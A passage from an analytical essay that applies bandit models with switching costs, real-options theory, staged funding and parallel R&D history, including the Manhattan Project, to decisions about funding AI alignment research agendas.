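When $p$ is between 0.08 and 0.24, the right choice is to continue whichever program is already running. This is hysteresis, because starting a program requires stronger evidence than continuing it. The economist Avinash Dixit found a similar gap in firms' decisions to enter and leave markets. Two funders can therefore agree that $p$ is 0.15, back different agendas, and both be right. The one still funding A stays only because of costs that lie ahead, which doesn't imply a low opinion of B or an attachment to sunk costs.

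If each switch costs $c$, the two thresholds are

$$p_{\text{start}} = \frac{1 + 1.9c}{11 + 0.9c} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1 - 0.1c}{11 + 0.9c}$$

When $c = 0$, the thresholds for starting and stopping B are both 1/11. As $c$ rises, the starting threshold moves much further than the stopping threshold. Someone who leaves A for B risks bearing the cost of two switches, whereas someone on B who is likely to leave anyway can only postpone the cost of one. In this example, a switching cost is therefore a strong reason for caution about starting something new but only a weak reason to continue with something that looks hopeless.

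The thresholds move together quickly as the loss from switching falls. If AI agents cut the loss from each switch to a quarter of a year's output, as they might for agendas with measurable goals, the range of $p$ in which a lab should stay with its current agenda shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.13. A lab that was right to stay with A at $p = 0.2$ should then try B, even though it has learned nothing new about either agenda.

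### Can a better score fix the problem?

*Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) proves that a funder cannot, in general, choose optimally by building the switching cost into each agenda's score and picking the highest.

No system that scores each option separately works when switching is costly, even if every switch costs the same. A score based on one option can't account for a cost that depends on both the old option and the new one. But scores fail even when each option has its own fixed cost of entering and its own fixed cost of leaving, and even when an option can also score higher while it is in use. The higher score is needed because, of two identical options, the one that needs no switch must be better.

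A high cost of returning to the current option is a reason not to leave it, but only if someone might return later. Whether returning makes sense depends on how the other options might turn out, so the current option can't be scored correctly without considering the alternatives.

Banks and Sundaram's counterexample uses two options like B, except that a success pays 1 per period. Each switch costs 0.5, and a payoff next period counts half as much as the same payoff now. The option in use has an 18% chance of success, and the alternative has a 54% chance. When each is compared with a guaranteed payoff, the current option scores 0.300 and the alternative 0.302, so any scoring system that handles the simpler comparisons correctly must lead to a switch.

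But the alternative gets 0.302 partly because someone who tried it and failed could go back to the certain payoff. Here they could only go back to an 18% chance, which isn't worth another switching cost, so the alternative is worth only 0.290. The best plan is to stay for one more period and switch if the current option fails.

A grant panel that ranks agendas by scoring each one separately can therefore make the wrong choice, even if every score is as accurate as possible. The panel would also have to consider what it would do next if the new agenda failed, and whether the old one would still exist.

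Banks and Sundaram point out an exception. In Weitzman's problem, where opening a box has a one-time cost and returning to it is free, scoring each box separately is optimal. Research comes close to this when most of the setup survives a pause. If trying B costs 1 but returning to A is free, the threshold for trying B falls from 0.24 to 0.18. A lab that can store its benchmarks, records and code and have agents resume the work is closer to this case than a lab whose team would scatter.

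### A rule with two scores

Although no scoring rule is always optimal, one could still be good enough to use. Asawa and Teneketzis (1996), in *Multi-armed bandits with switching penalties*, proposed giving each option two scores. The score for continuing is its ordinary Gittins index. The score for switching in is lower, because the setup cost comes out of the payoff before the division:

$$G_{\text{in}} = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_t\right] - c}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t\right]}$$

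The rule is to stay with the current option unless another's score for switching in is higher than the current one's score for continuing.

In the example with A and B, this rule stops B at the right value of $p$, where B's score for continuing falls to 0.9, A's score for switching in. But the rule starts B too soon. At $p = 0.2$, B's score for switching in is 1.07 and A's score for continuing is 1, so following the rule means switching to B, which lowers the total from 10 to 9.48. The rule starts B whenever $p$ is above 0.18, which would be correct if returning to A were free. Neither B's score for switching in nor A's score for continuing includes the cost of that return.

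Asawa and Teneketzis proved that an optimal decision-maker needs to reconsider only when an option reaches the quitting time that achieves its score, though they did not present their scores as a full solution. For B, the quitting time comes after one year, when the result is in. If a funder can say in advance when an agenda should produce telling evidence, a review before that date has little purpose, and an annual review of every program may only create opportunities to switch too early. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the other options don't change in the meantime.

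Niño-Mora (2007), in *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties I*, compared the two-score rule with the optimum on 100 random problems small enough for a computer to solve exactly. Each problem had two projects that could be in any of ten states, with a random payoff between 0 and 1 for each state and random probabilities of moving between states. He varied the setup cost from 0 to 1 and the discount factor from 0.2 to 0.9.

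The rule fell short of the optimum by less than 0.25% on average. With three projects of eight states each, the average shortfall was below 0.3% and never more than 40% of the shortfall from the plain Gittins index, which ignores switching costs. The rule did worst when the setup cost was about 0.3. When the setup cost was about 0.9 or higher, the rule matched the optimum, because the best plan was to pick one project and stay with it, and the rule picked the right one.

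These results are encouraging, but the loss in the A and B example is around 5%, about twenty times the average in the tests. Averages over random problems can hide cases like this one. In the tests, a project doing badly could easily recover by chance. An agenda that rests on a false assumption is more like B, which never recovers once a year of work has shown that it yields nothing. The loss in the tests also grew as the discount factor rose, and the tests stopped at 0.9, so they don't cover more patient funders.

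A funder could use the two scores as a first check, then work through the close cases by hand, taking into account the cost of returning to a dropped agenda.

### Do switching costs matter in the long run?

Other papers drop discounting and study how regret grows over many rounds. Regret is the difference between what the best single option would have earned and what the decision rule earned. For a funder who decides once a year, the number of rounds, $T$, is the number of years until the deadline.

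Suppose first that each option's payoffs are random but their average never changes. Any rule that works reasonably well on all problems of this kind must have a regret of at least about $C \log T$, where $C$ depends on how far apart the options are and how hard they are to tell apart. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, derive this bound for a much wider class of problems and then apply it to bandits with a fixed switching cost. The switching cost doesn't appear in $C$, because a learner can test options in longer and longer blocks, making switches so rare that they hardly add to the regret.

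*Gittins index for simple family of Markov bandit processes with switching cost* (2019) also shows that an index rule is optimal despite switching costs, in this case when the decision-maker cares only about the average payoff over unlimited time and each option has a finite number of states. The costs of a few early switches don't affect an average over unlimited time.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) showed in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that if payoffs can instead vary arbitrarily over time, even the best rule's worst-case regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds with switching costs, compared with $T^{1/2}$ without them. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of about 100 instead of about 32.

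Dekel and colleagues proved their result by constructing a case in which the rewards of all the options rise and fall together, and one option is always better than the rest by the same small amount. The shared movements drift over both short and long periods, so a player who stays with one option can't tell whether a good run comes from the option or from the drift. The player has to keep switching to find out, and each switch carries a penalty. If the shared movements were independent from one round to the next, the player could average them out by playing each of the $n$ options for one long stretch, which would take only $n-1$ switches.

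Alignment research has shared movements of this kind. When stronger models or cheaper computing power make every agenda more productive, a funder who watches only the favourite will see steady progress and may credit the agenda. But the funder may not have to switch to learn whether other agendas are progressing too. If a player can see the reward every option would have given, worst-case regret grows only as $T^{1/2}$, even when switching is costly. Reading the results of programs that others fund is a partial substitute for moving money, as long as those programs exist and their results are published.

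Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the exact rate up to a constant. For $n$ options and a switching cost of 1, it is

$$\frac{n^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2 + T/n)}$$

or $T$ itself, if that is smaller. The logarithm means that the best rule does slightly better than researchers had thought possible. The standard method had been to divide time into blocks and play one option throughout each block. Gan's method makes a few switches at random times within each block and gives the most weight to payoffs just before and after a switch, when the shared drift has had little time to move. A funder could use a similar idea by comparing two agendas during the handover from one to the other, when they have the same models and computing power, instead of comparing this year's results with those from three years ago.

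### Few decisions and late results

None of these long-run results applies directly to a funder who makes ten decisions. With five agendas and ten rounds, Gan's formula comes to about 6.4 before multiplying by an unknown constant, while the maximum possible regret is about 10 before switching costs. Switching costs are also not negligible over ten years. Trying each of five agendas once takes four switches, and if each switch loses a year of output, switching uses up 40% of the time.

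*Phase Transitions and Cyclic Phenomena in Bandits with Switching Constraints* covers the case where the number of switches is limited and payoffs are random but stable. As the limit rises, the best achievable regret stays the same for a while and then drops sharply. One extra switch often doesn't help, because the decision-maker needs enough extra switches for another full round of comparisons to do better. A funder who can change course only twice in a decade may do better to compare two agendas properly than to look briefly at four.

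The Gittins index also stops being optimal when there is a fixed deadline, because it requires the value of the future to shrink by the same proportion each period. The example can still be solved directly. Suppose $N$ years remain, each counts equally, and nothing after the deadline counts. With a switching cost of 1, someone on A should try B if $p$ exceeds $3/(N+2)$, and someone on B should leave if $p$ is below $1/(N+2)$.

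| Years left | Try B if switching is free | Leave A for B | Leave B for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 0.09 | above 0.25 | below 0.08 |
| 5 | above 0.17 | above 0.43 | below 0.14 |
| 3 | above 0.25 | above 0.60 | below 0.20 |

With three years left, funders should leave A for B only if B is more likely than not to succeed. The width of the range of probabilities in which they should stay with their current agenda also grows, from 0.17 to 0.40. Funders who expect an early deadline should therefore switch less often than those who expect a late one, even if they otherwise agree. They also have more reason to abandon a doubtful B, because the threshold for leaving it rises from 0.08 to 0.20.

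The models also assume that each payoff is visible as soon as it arrives. In alignment, the payoff that matters is whether a method keeps a very capable system safe, which nobody can observe until such a system exists. Until then, funders see papers, benchmark scores and expert opinions.

Suppose, again with $\beta = 0.9$ and a switching cost of 1, that B takes three years to show whether it works. The threshold for leaving A rises from 0.24 to 0.33, because a failure now wastes three years. If nobody ever finds out whether B works, its expected payoff alone has to justify the switch, and the threshold rises to 0.55, more than twice its original value. An agenda with early and reliable signs of failure is therefore worth trying at a much lower probability of success than one without them.

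### Several agendas at once, and agendas that change while idle

Gittins's model allows work on only one option at a time, but a funder can pay for several. Glazebrook and Minty argue that putting too much money or staff in one place is usually far from optimal, and they note that Gittins already faced this problem in pharmaceutical research. In their model, any set of projects that fits within a fixed budget can run at once, and switching a project on or off can both reduce the payoff and use up some of the budget. Their index measures the payoff a project can earn per unit of resource.

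The simplest way to use the scores is to fund projects from the highest score downwards until the next one doesn't fit the budget. This can leave money unspent, so the paper also suggests choosing the affordable set with the highest total of score times resources used, which performed strongly in its numerical tests. The model treats each project as either on or off, so it doesn't determine how large a program should be. It also treats projects as independent, so it leaves out correlated failure, which is one of the reasons for working on several agendas in parallel.

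Most of these models also assign the same switching cost to every move into a given option. Myers and Hill's studies of scientists suggest that this cost is much lower when a team moves to a neighbouring topic than when it moves to a distant one. Guha and Munagala's *Multi-armed Bandits with Metric Switching Costs* treats options as locations and makes the switching cost depend on the distance between them. The order of trials then matters. A lab that wants to try both a new interpretability method and a new theoretical approach might start with the interpretability method because its team is already nearby, even if the theoretical approach looks slightly better.

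Standard bandit models assume that an idle option stays as it was, which may be the assumption that fits alignment worst. An agenda can improve while a funder ignores it, because other people work on it or because better AI models make its experiments easier. It can also get worse as its former staff take other jobs. Restless bandits, which the mathematician Peter Whittle introduced in the 1980s, allow for such changes.

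Whittle's index scores an option by the subsidy for leaving it idle that would make working on it and resting it equally good. This is the same as the Gittins index if idle options don't change. If they do change, some problems have no consistent index of this kind, and following the index is not generally optimal even where one exists. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) gives a related rule that is guaranteed to achieve at least half of the best possible result for one class of restless bandits with closing and setup costs. That is a weak guarantee for a funder, although the rule may usually do much better.

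Restlessness can affect whether to switch now, even when B is clearly worth trying. Suppose that $p$ is 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.24 for a cost of 1 per switch, but that improving AI agents will reduce this cost to 0.25 from next year. Moving to B now is worth 11.14, while working on A for one more year and then moving is worth 11.70, so the funder should wait. If instead B's last few experts were about to leave, starting B would cost more next year, which would be a reason to move now.

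Niño-Mora reports in his review that finding the best policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard, which means there is probably no efficient method for large problems. This is less of an obstacle for funders, who have few agendas to compare. Five agendas with ten possible states each make 100,000 combinations, or 500,000 if the program also tracks which agenda is running, and an ordinary computer can handle that. Finding believable inputs is much harder, because nobody knows $p$ for debate or agent foundations, or how quickly either would improve if left to others.

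Even so, a rough calculation can show which disagreements affect the decision. In the original example, with a switching cost of 1, colleagues who put $p$ at 0.10 and 0.20 should make the same decision, whichever agenda they are working on now. They would do better to spend their time estimating the switching cost, because if it were 0.25, they would disagree about whether to leave A.

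## What do real-options models say about waiting, stopping and keeping a program alive?

In most bandit models, people learn about an agenda only by working on it. Real-options models also allow for news that arrives while nobody is working, such as a fall in the price of computing power. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to start, expand, pause or end a project later, when the decision-maker knows more. The name comes from finance, where a call option lets its holder buy a share later at a price agreed today. Similarly, a foundation with a promising proposal can fund the program now or keep the money and decide next year.

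### Why break-even is too low a bar

The usual rule for investors is to go ahead with a project if its expected benefits, discounted to today, are at least as large as its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses an example to show why this rule fails when an investor can wait but can't get the money back. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now yields an average profit of $300.

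An investor who waits a year can see whether the price rises and build the factory only if it does. That plan is worth $386 today, even though it gives up the first year's sale and has only a 50% chance of leading to a factory. Building immediately is better only if the factory costs less than $642, so its expected value has to be at least about 1.7 times its cost. If the investor had to build now or never, the expected value would only have to cover the cost.

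In real projects the expected value keeps moving, and there is no single date when the uncertainty ends. For reasonable assumptions about this movement, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs, as McDonald and Siegel found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). If a project costs $I$ and would be worth $V$ on starting, the investor should start once $V$ reaches

$$V^* = I\,\frac{b}{b-1}$$

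where

$$b = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate. The payout rate, $\delta$, is the share of the project's value, $V$, that the investor gives up with each year of delay. Volatility, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in $V$. When $V$ rises by 1%, the option to invest becomes $b$% more valuable. Since $b$ is always above 1, the threshold is above the cost.

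Suppose the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4%. With volatility of 20%, $b$ is 2 and the project should be worth twice its cost before anyone starts it. With volatility of 40%, $b$ is about 1.37 and the threshold rises to 3.7 times the cost.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994), the standard book on the subject, applies this reasoning to factories, product development and hiring, and a research program consists mostly of hiring. But the higher threshold applies only to spending that a funder could not recover. If half of a new team could move to a neighbouring agenda with little loss, only the other half of the setup cost is irreversible, and the threshold should be correspondingly closer to break-even.

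### Why a losing program may deserve more time

Stopping is also hard to reverse. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, worked out when a firm should enter and leave a market. If prices never changed, the firm should enter when its revenue covers its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry. It should leave when revenue falls below running costs by more than the interest on the cost of leaving. Uncertainty raises the price at which the firm should enter and lowers the price at which it should leave.

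Suppose a research program costs $1 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, and closing it is free. The interest rate is 4%, and the value of the program's yearly output has a volatility of 20% and no expected trend. If that value were sure to stay constant, a funder should start the program if the value is above $1.04 million and stop it if the value is below $1 million. Under Dixit's equations, which account for the volatility, the funder should wait to start until the value rises to $1.42 million and stop only when it falls to $0.75 million.

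A program that costs $1 million a year and produces $800,000 in benefits should therefore continue. The funder loses $200,000 a year but keeps the chance of a recovery without paying to set the program up again. If the annual benefits fall below $750,000, the loss outweighs the value of that chance.

Cheaper restarts narrow this gap surprisingly little. If AI agents cut the setup cost by 75%, to $250,000, the funder should start at $1.23 million and stop at $0.83 million, which narrows the gap by only about 40%. A similar cut almost closed the gap in the bandit example with agendas A and B, because B's uncertainty ended after one year of work. Here the value keeps changing, and a funder who reacted to every change would pay the setup cost repeatedly.

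Firms do seem to behave like this. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they invest only when prices are well above average cost and then stay in business through long periods of losses. Pindyck gives the example of copper mines built in the 1970s, when prices were high. Many kept operating in the mid-1980s, when copper was cheaper in real terms than at any time since the Great Depression. But managers who couldn't admit a mistake would also have kept their mines open, so the behavior doesn't show that the owners were calculating correctly.

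Patience also makes sense only if an agenda has a real chance of recovery. It has no such chance once experiments have refuted its main assumption, so the funder should close it then without waiting for the losses to grow.

Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, found that it can even be right to abandon research while it still has a positive expected profit. In this model, a discovery comes at a random time and the firm immediately sells the patent for whatever it is worth that day. A firm that makes its discovery in a bad year has to sell at a low price, so it may do better to pause research and resume when the market improves. This happens when setup costs are small and discoveries come quickly.

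That reason for stopping mostly doesn't apply to alignment. If a team finds a reliable way to detect deception two years before anybody needs it, the method will usually still be available when it's needed. The reason applies more strongly to results that expire, such as a detailed study of one model that its developer is about to replace.

### Does the news come from waiting or from working?

Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait depends on what resolves it. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1993) distinguishes uncertainty about how much work a project will take (technical uncertainty) from uncertainty about outside conditions such as wages, prices and regulations. People resolve technical uncertainty only by doing the work, but they learn about outside conditions whether or not they work on the project.

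Pindyck's 1992 working-paper version has an example of each. In one, finishing a project pays $2.80. The first phase costs $1, after which the project is equally likely to be finished or to need another $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the project looks like a loss. But the investor can quit if the project turns out to need the extra $4, so starting is worth $1.40 (half of $2.80) minus $1, or $0.40.

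In the other example, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal chances, whatever the investor does. Starting now yields a profit of $0.20. Waiting and investing only if the cost falls yields an average profit of $0.60, ignoring interest.

Technical uncertainty can justify starting projects that look quite bad. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a project's total cost, as a fraction of the expected cost. If the interest rate is zero and outside conditions are stable, Pindyck's formulas imply that an investor should start as long as the expected cost is below

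$$K^* = V\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\right)$$

The expected cost can be 20% higher than the value of the finished project at $s = 0.5$, and 50% higher at $s = 1$. The investor doesn't expect to pay all of it, because many of the expensive cases will end early.

When both kinds of uncertainty are present, outside conditions tend to matter more. Pindyck calculated the highest expected cost at which an investor should start a project that will be worth 10 when finished, with interest at 5% and a limit of 2 on spending per year:

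| | Stable outside conditions | 20% yearly volatility in outside costs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work known | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Amount of work very uncertain ($s = 1$) | 13.8 | 7.6 |

Pindyck expected research and development to be the exception, with technical uncertainty so large that more uncertainty would usually favor starting.

Alignment agendas face a lot of technical uncertainty. Researchers have to run debates between very capable models to find out whether human judges can pick the honest side, and they need interpretability research to learn whether the parts that a sparse autoencoder finds are the ones the model uses.

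But outside conditions also change unusually fast for a research field. Alignment researchers don't control how capable the next models will be, whether those models will be built in a new way, or how much computing power will cost. They also don't control their own funding, which, as Stan reports, may come to depend on the share prices of AI companies. For example, Resolution, a new nonprofit that uses AI to help with alignment theory, argues in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that frontier systems have only recently become good enough to make nontrivial theoretical progress. If that is right, a funder who had postponed a large theory program until now would get more from each researcher, but would have missed the theory that people could have done in the meantime.

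A funder can often handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately by running a small experiment now and deciding later whether to expand. The experiment addresses the technical question, and the delay allows time for outside news to arrive. This works less well for an agenda that needs a large team before it can produce any evidence.

### What a deadline does to the value of waiting

Waiting is worth less if the chance to invest may disappear. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper considers an inventor whose product could become worthless overnight because a rival launches a better one. A yearly chance $\lambda$ of such an event has the same effect on the threshold as adding $\lambda$ to the interest rate. The deadline for alignment research can play the part of the rival. With an interest rate of 4% and no expected trend in the program's value, the thresholds are:

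| Yearly chance that the deadline arrives | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 times the cost | 3.7 times the cost |
| 10% | 1.5 times the cost | 2.1 times the cost |
| 20% | 1.3 times the cost | 1.8 times the cost |

If the deadline's date is known, the threshold has no simple formula, but it falls to break-even at the last moment when starting could still help.

A possible deadline lowers the threshold for starting a program, but it also makes the program less valuable. Take a program that costs $10 million and would be worth $20 million without a deadline, which is just enough to justify starting it at 20% volatility. Suppose it produces all its benefit three years after it starts, and the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year. The program has a 51% chance of finishing in time, so it is now worth about $10.2 million. That is below the new threshold of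 $13.3 million, so the funder should not start it. If the same program needed only six months, it would be worth $17.9 million and the funder should start immediately.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives two reasons for hurrying. Transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Because hiring takes time, waiting is harmful even if the deadline is far off, and the formula represents this as a higher payout rate $\delta$. Raising $\delta$ from 4% to 8%, with 20% volatility, lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.4 times the cost. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, compared with $351 million in 2025, though most of its teams still hedge across early and late deadlines.

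### Nobody can look up the volatility of a research agenda

The strongest objection to using these models for alignment is that their inputs come from markets. Option pricing works if investors can trade something whose price moves in step with the project's value. An oil company can estimate how volatile oil prices are from trading data, but no such asset exists for agent foundations. Pindyck acknowledges that without such an asset, an investor can still calculate a threshold, but no theory determines the right discount rate.

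McDonald and Siegel thought that governments could use their method anyway, for instance to decide whether to build a canal through the Everglades, with analysts' best guess in place of a market value. For an alignment agenda, that guess is very rough. Two reasonable people could put the volatility at 20% and 40%, and the second would then demand almost twice as much value as the first before starting. The model also assumes that the investor knows today's $V$ exactly and is unsure only about its future, whereas a funder doesn't know what the debate agenda is worth even now.

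A funder could estimate each agenda's value every year and measure how much the estimates change. This would be better than inventing a figure, but it would measure changes in the funder's opinion, which may reflect fashion more than the research.

The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact figures, and doesn't depend on them. A program that is expensive to set up needs to be clearly better than break-even before it starts, and a temporary loss is not enough reason to close it. I don't think anyone should calculate $V^*$ to one decimal place and fund whatever exceeds it. Funders don't need a market price to ask whether the next important news will come from waiting or from working, and they don't need a volatility estimate to decide whether to keep a small team or pay in stages.

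### What a maintenance team is worth

Mine owners have long been able to suspend work at a mine instead of closing it for good. An idle mine can flood or cave in, so an owner who may want to reopen it pays for upkeep. The equivalent for a research program is a maintenance team, a small group that stays so that the program can expand again without a full restart.

Let $m$ be the yearly cost of the team and $q$ the chance in any year that the funder will want the program back. Let $R$ be the extra cost of restarting from nothing instead of from the team. Each year the funder pays $m$ and has a chance $q$ of saving $R$, so the team is worth keeping if

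$$m < qR$$

If restarting from nothing would cost $20 million more than restarting a program that was kept alive, and the chance of wanting the program back is 5% a year, keeping it alive is worth at most $1 million a year. The average wait would be 20 years, and upkeep at $1 million a year would use up the $20 million saving in that time.

One might expect interest and the deadline to change this limit, since the saving lies in the future. But the upkeep lies in the future too. With an interest rate $r$ and a yearly chance $\lambda$ that the deadline arrives, the expected totals are

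$$\text{upkeep} = \frac{m}{r+\lambda+q} \qquad\qquad \text{saving} = \frac{qR}{r+\lambda+q}$$

and the comparison is the same as before. The deadline matters in another way, because once it is too close for a revived program to finish, nobody will want the program back and $q$ drops to zero.

A maintenance team also saves time. If it lets the program return to full strength $D$ years sooner, and each of those years is worth $B$, the limit rises to

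$$m < q(R + BD)$$

Suppose a restart takes two years from nothing but six months with a team in place, and the revived program would do $10 million worth of good a year. The year and a half saved is worth $15 million, which raises the limit from $1 million to $1.75 million. If the program is likely to be wanted in an emergency, $B$ could be much larger than in ordinary times, and saving time could be the main reason for keeping the team.

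But a small team can't preserve everything. At $150 an hour, the rate for researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment, $1 million pays for about three people, who won't remember everything that thirty knew, as Britain's slow start on its own atomic bomb suggests. If the team saves only half of the $20 million, the limit in the last example falls to $1.25 million. However, these people also do research while they wait. If a team costs $1 million and produces $400,000 worth of results a year, its net cost is $600,000, which is the figure that should stay below the limit.

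The hardest number to estimate is $q$. If $R$ is $20 million and time doesn't matter, colleagues who put $q$ at 2% and 10% will get limits of $400,000 and $2 million. They will disagree about keeping a team of five but should agree to keep one person. That person can also help estimate $q$, since someone who still follows the subject is more likely to notice when a new model or method makes the program promising again. The funder should still get a second opinion, because the last member of a program may be reluctant to report that it will never be needed.

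The same rule justifies much less spending on programs that AI agents can restart. If a restart costs only $500,000 and $q$ is 5%, the limit is $25,000 a year. That is enough to store the code, benchmarks and records in good order, but not to employ a researcher.

### Paying in stages

A funder who pays for a program in stages buys the option to stop. Pindyck gives the example of drug development, where a company first searches for a compound, then tests it, and builds a factory only if the tests go well. By paying for each stage, the company buys the right to begin the next. Paying in stages is most valuable if the early stages are cheap and reveal a lot.

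The largest recent example in alignment is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving. It is Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant so far. The two organizations went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks and announced it in July 2026, a month after Resolution's founding, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). Resolution describes the grant as a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.

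The published conditions concern Resolution's growth, not its findings. If Resolution can't recruit enough good researchers, it won't receive money it couldn't use well, which is a sensible protection for a grant to such a new organization. But successful hiring is only weak evidence that the research is working, because a team could recruit well and meet the conditions while its central approach was failing.

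To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 30% chance that, by the time the $52 million is due, the evidence shows that the approach won't work. Making the payment conditional on findings would then save $15.6 million on average. If hiring goes well in four out of five of those cases, making it conditional on hiring alone would save only $3.1 million.

Making funding conditional on findings also has problems. Resolution says it will either make progress or find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. If $52 million depended on favorable findings, its researchers would have a strong motive not to find the obstacles. A better condition would reward a clear answer of either kind, but few people outside the team could judge whether an answer was clear. Strict conditions also make jobs less secure. Tham and colleagues found that even short funding gaps drive junior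 researchers away, and people with good offers from AI companies may not join a program that could close in a year.

Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has demonstrated success, so its findings may still affect whether funders back the next round. By then, however, the $108 million will be committed and much of it probably spent.

Coefficient Giving has also made an initial grant of $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. A small first grant lets a funder act quickly and leave most of the decision for later. This approach suits an institute that can start with a few people better than one that needs a large team and much computing power from the start.

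## When is it better to run several agendas at once?

Paying in stages lets a funder stop a program when the evidence no longer supports it. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson applied the same idea to several programs at once. If nobody can tell which design is best, an organization can start several and drop the less promising ones as its estimates improve. Nelson thought this suited US Air Force projects that sought a large technical advance, where engineers were very unsure which design to pursue and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

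### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from a 1961 article by Nelson. The air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and reveals whether a design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. If every prototype is poor, the air force has to finish a poor design.

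| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

A second prototype saves time and money because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

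Scherer objects that Nelson ignored trying designs one after another. Suppose the air force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is poor too. That plan costs $80.4 million, less than any plan in the table, but takes 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the total is $146.1 million, which is worse than building two or three at once. Parallel work mostly saves time, so it is worth more when a deadline is close.

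Nelson's example also leaves out the cost of dropping a design. If closing each rejected team costs $5 million, two prototypes are better than three, and if it costs more than $9.2 million, the air force should build only one. A funder that expects to close most of the programs it starts should therefore start fewer, unless their staff can move to the program that survives.

### The Manhattan Project

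Nelson's main real-world example was the American atomic bomb project, which *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) examines in detail. A bomb needed either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium-235, which makes up 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. By 1941 physicists had identified seven ways to separate it.

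By May 1942 the US atomic bomb project was supporting five routes to fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of its leaders, argued against dropping any of them yet. He thought they looked equally promising, but that some would probably take six months or a year longer than others, so discarding two or three could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

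The estimates were as poor as Conant feared. According to Scherer, the ranking of the routes changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled the centrifuge production plant less than a year later. When General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, they said within a factor of ten.

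Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time:

| Site | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant (uranium) | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic plant (uranium) | $478 million |
| Thermal diffusion plant (uranium) | $16 million |
| Hanford works (plutonium) | $390 million |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million |
| Whole project, including other costs | $1,890 million |

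About 74% of the money went to the four production sites and 4% went to Los Alamos. Nelson advised running approaches in parallel while they are cheap and choosing before the expensive stage. Groves instead built several full-scale plants, because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first and considered time more important than money. The work on bomb designs is closer to what Nelson advised, and to what an alignment funder could afford.

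At Los Alamos, the preferred bomb design was the gun, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. Its designers expected it to work with both uranium and plutonium. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. In the autumn of 1943, the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that implosion could be more efficient than the gun, and Oppenheimer assigned more people to it.

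In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron. In a gun-type bomb, the two pieces of plutonium would begin to react before they met, and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun on July 17. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, the alternative, implosion, still looked unlikely to work at that point.

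Within two weeks Oppenheimer had moved most of the laboratory's effort to implosion. Seidel reports in *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'* that the staff grew from about 1,100 to more than 2,500 within a year. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb on July 16, 1945. Oppenheimer could reorganize that quickly because implosion already had a leader for the explosives work, a new site, and a method for setting off all the charges at once. If Los Alamos had put everyone on the gun design, it would have had to start all of this in the summer of 1944.

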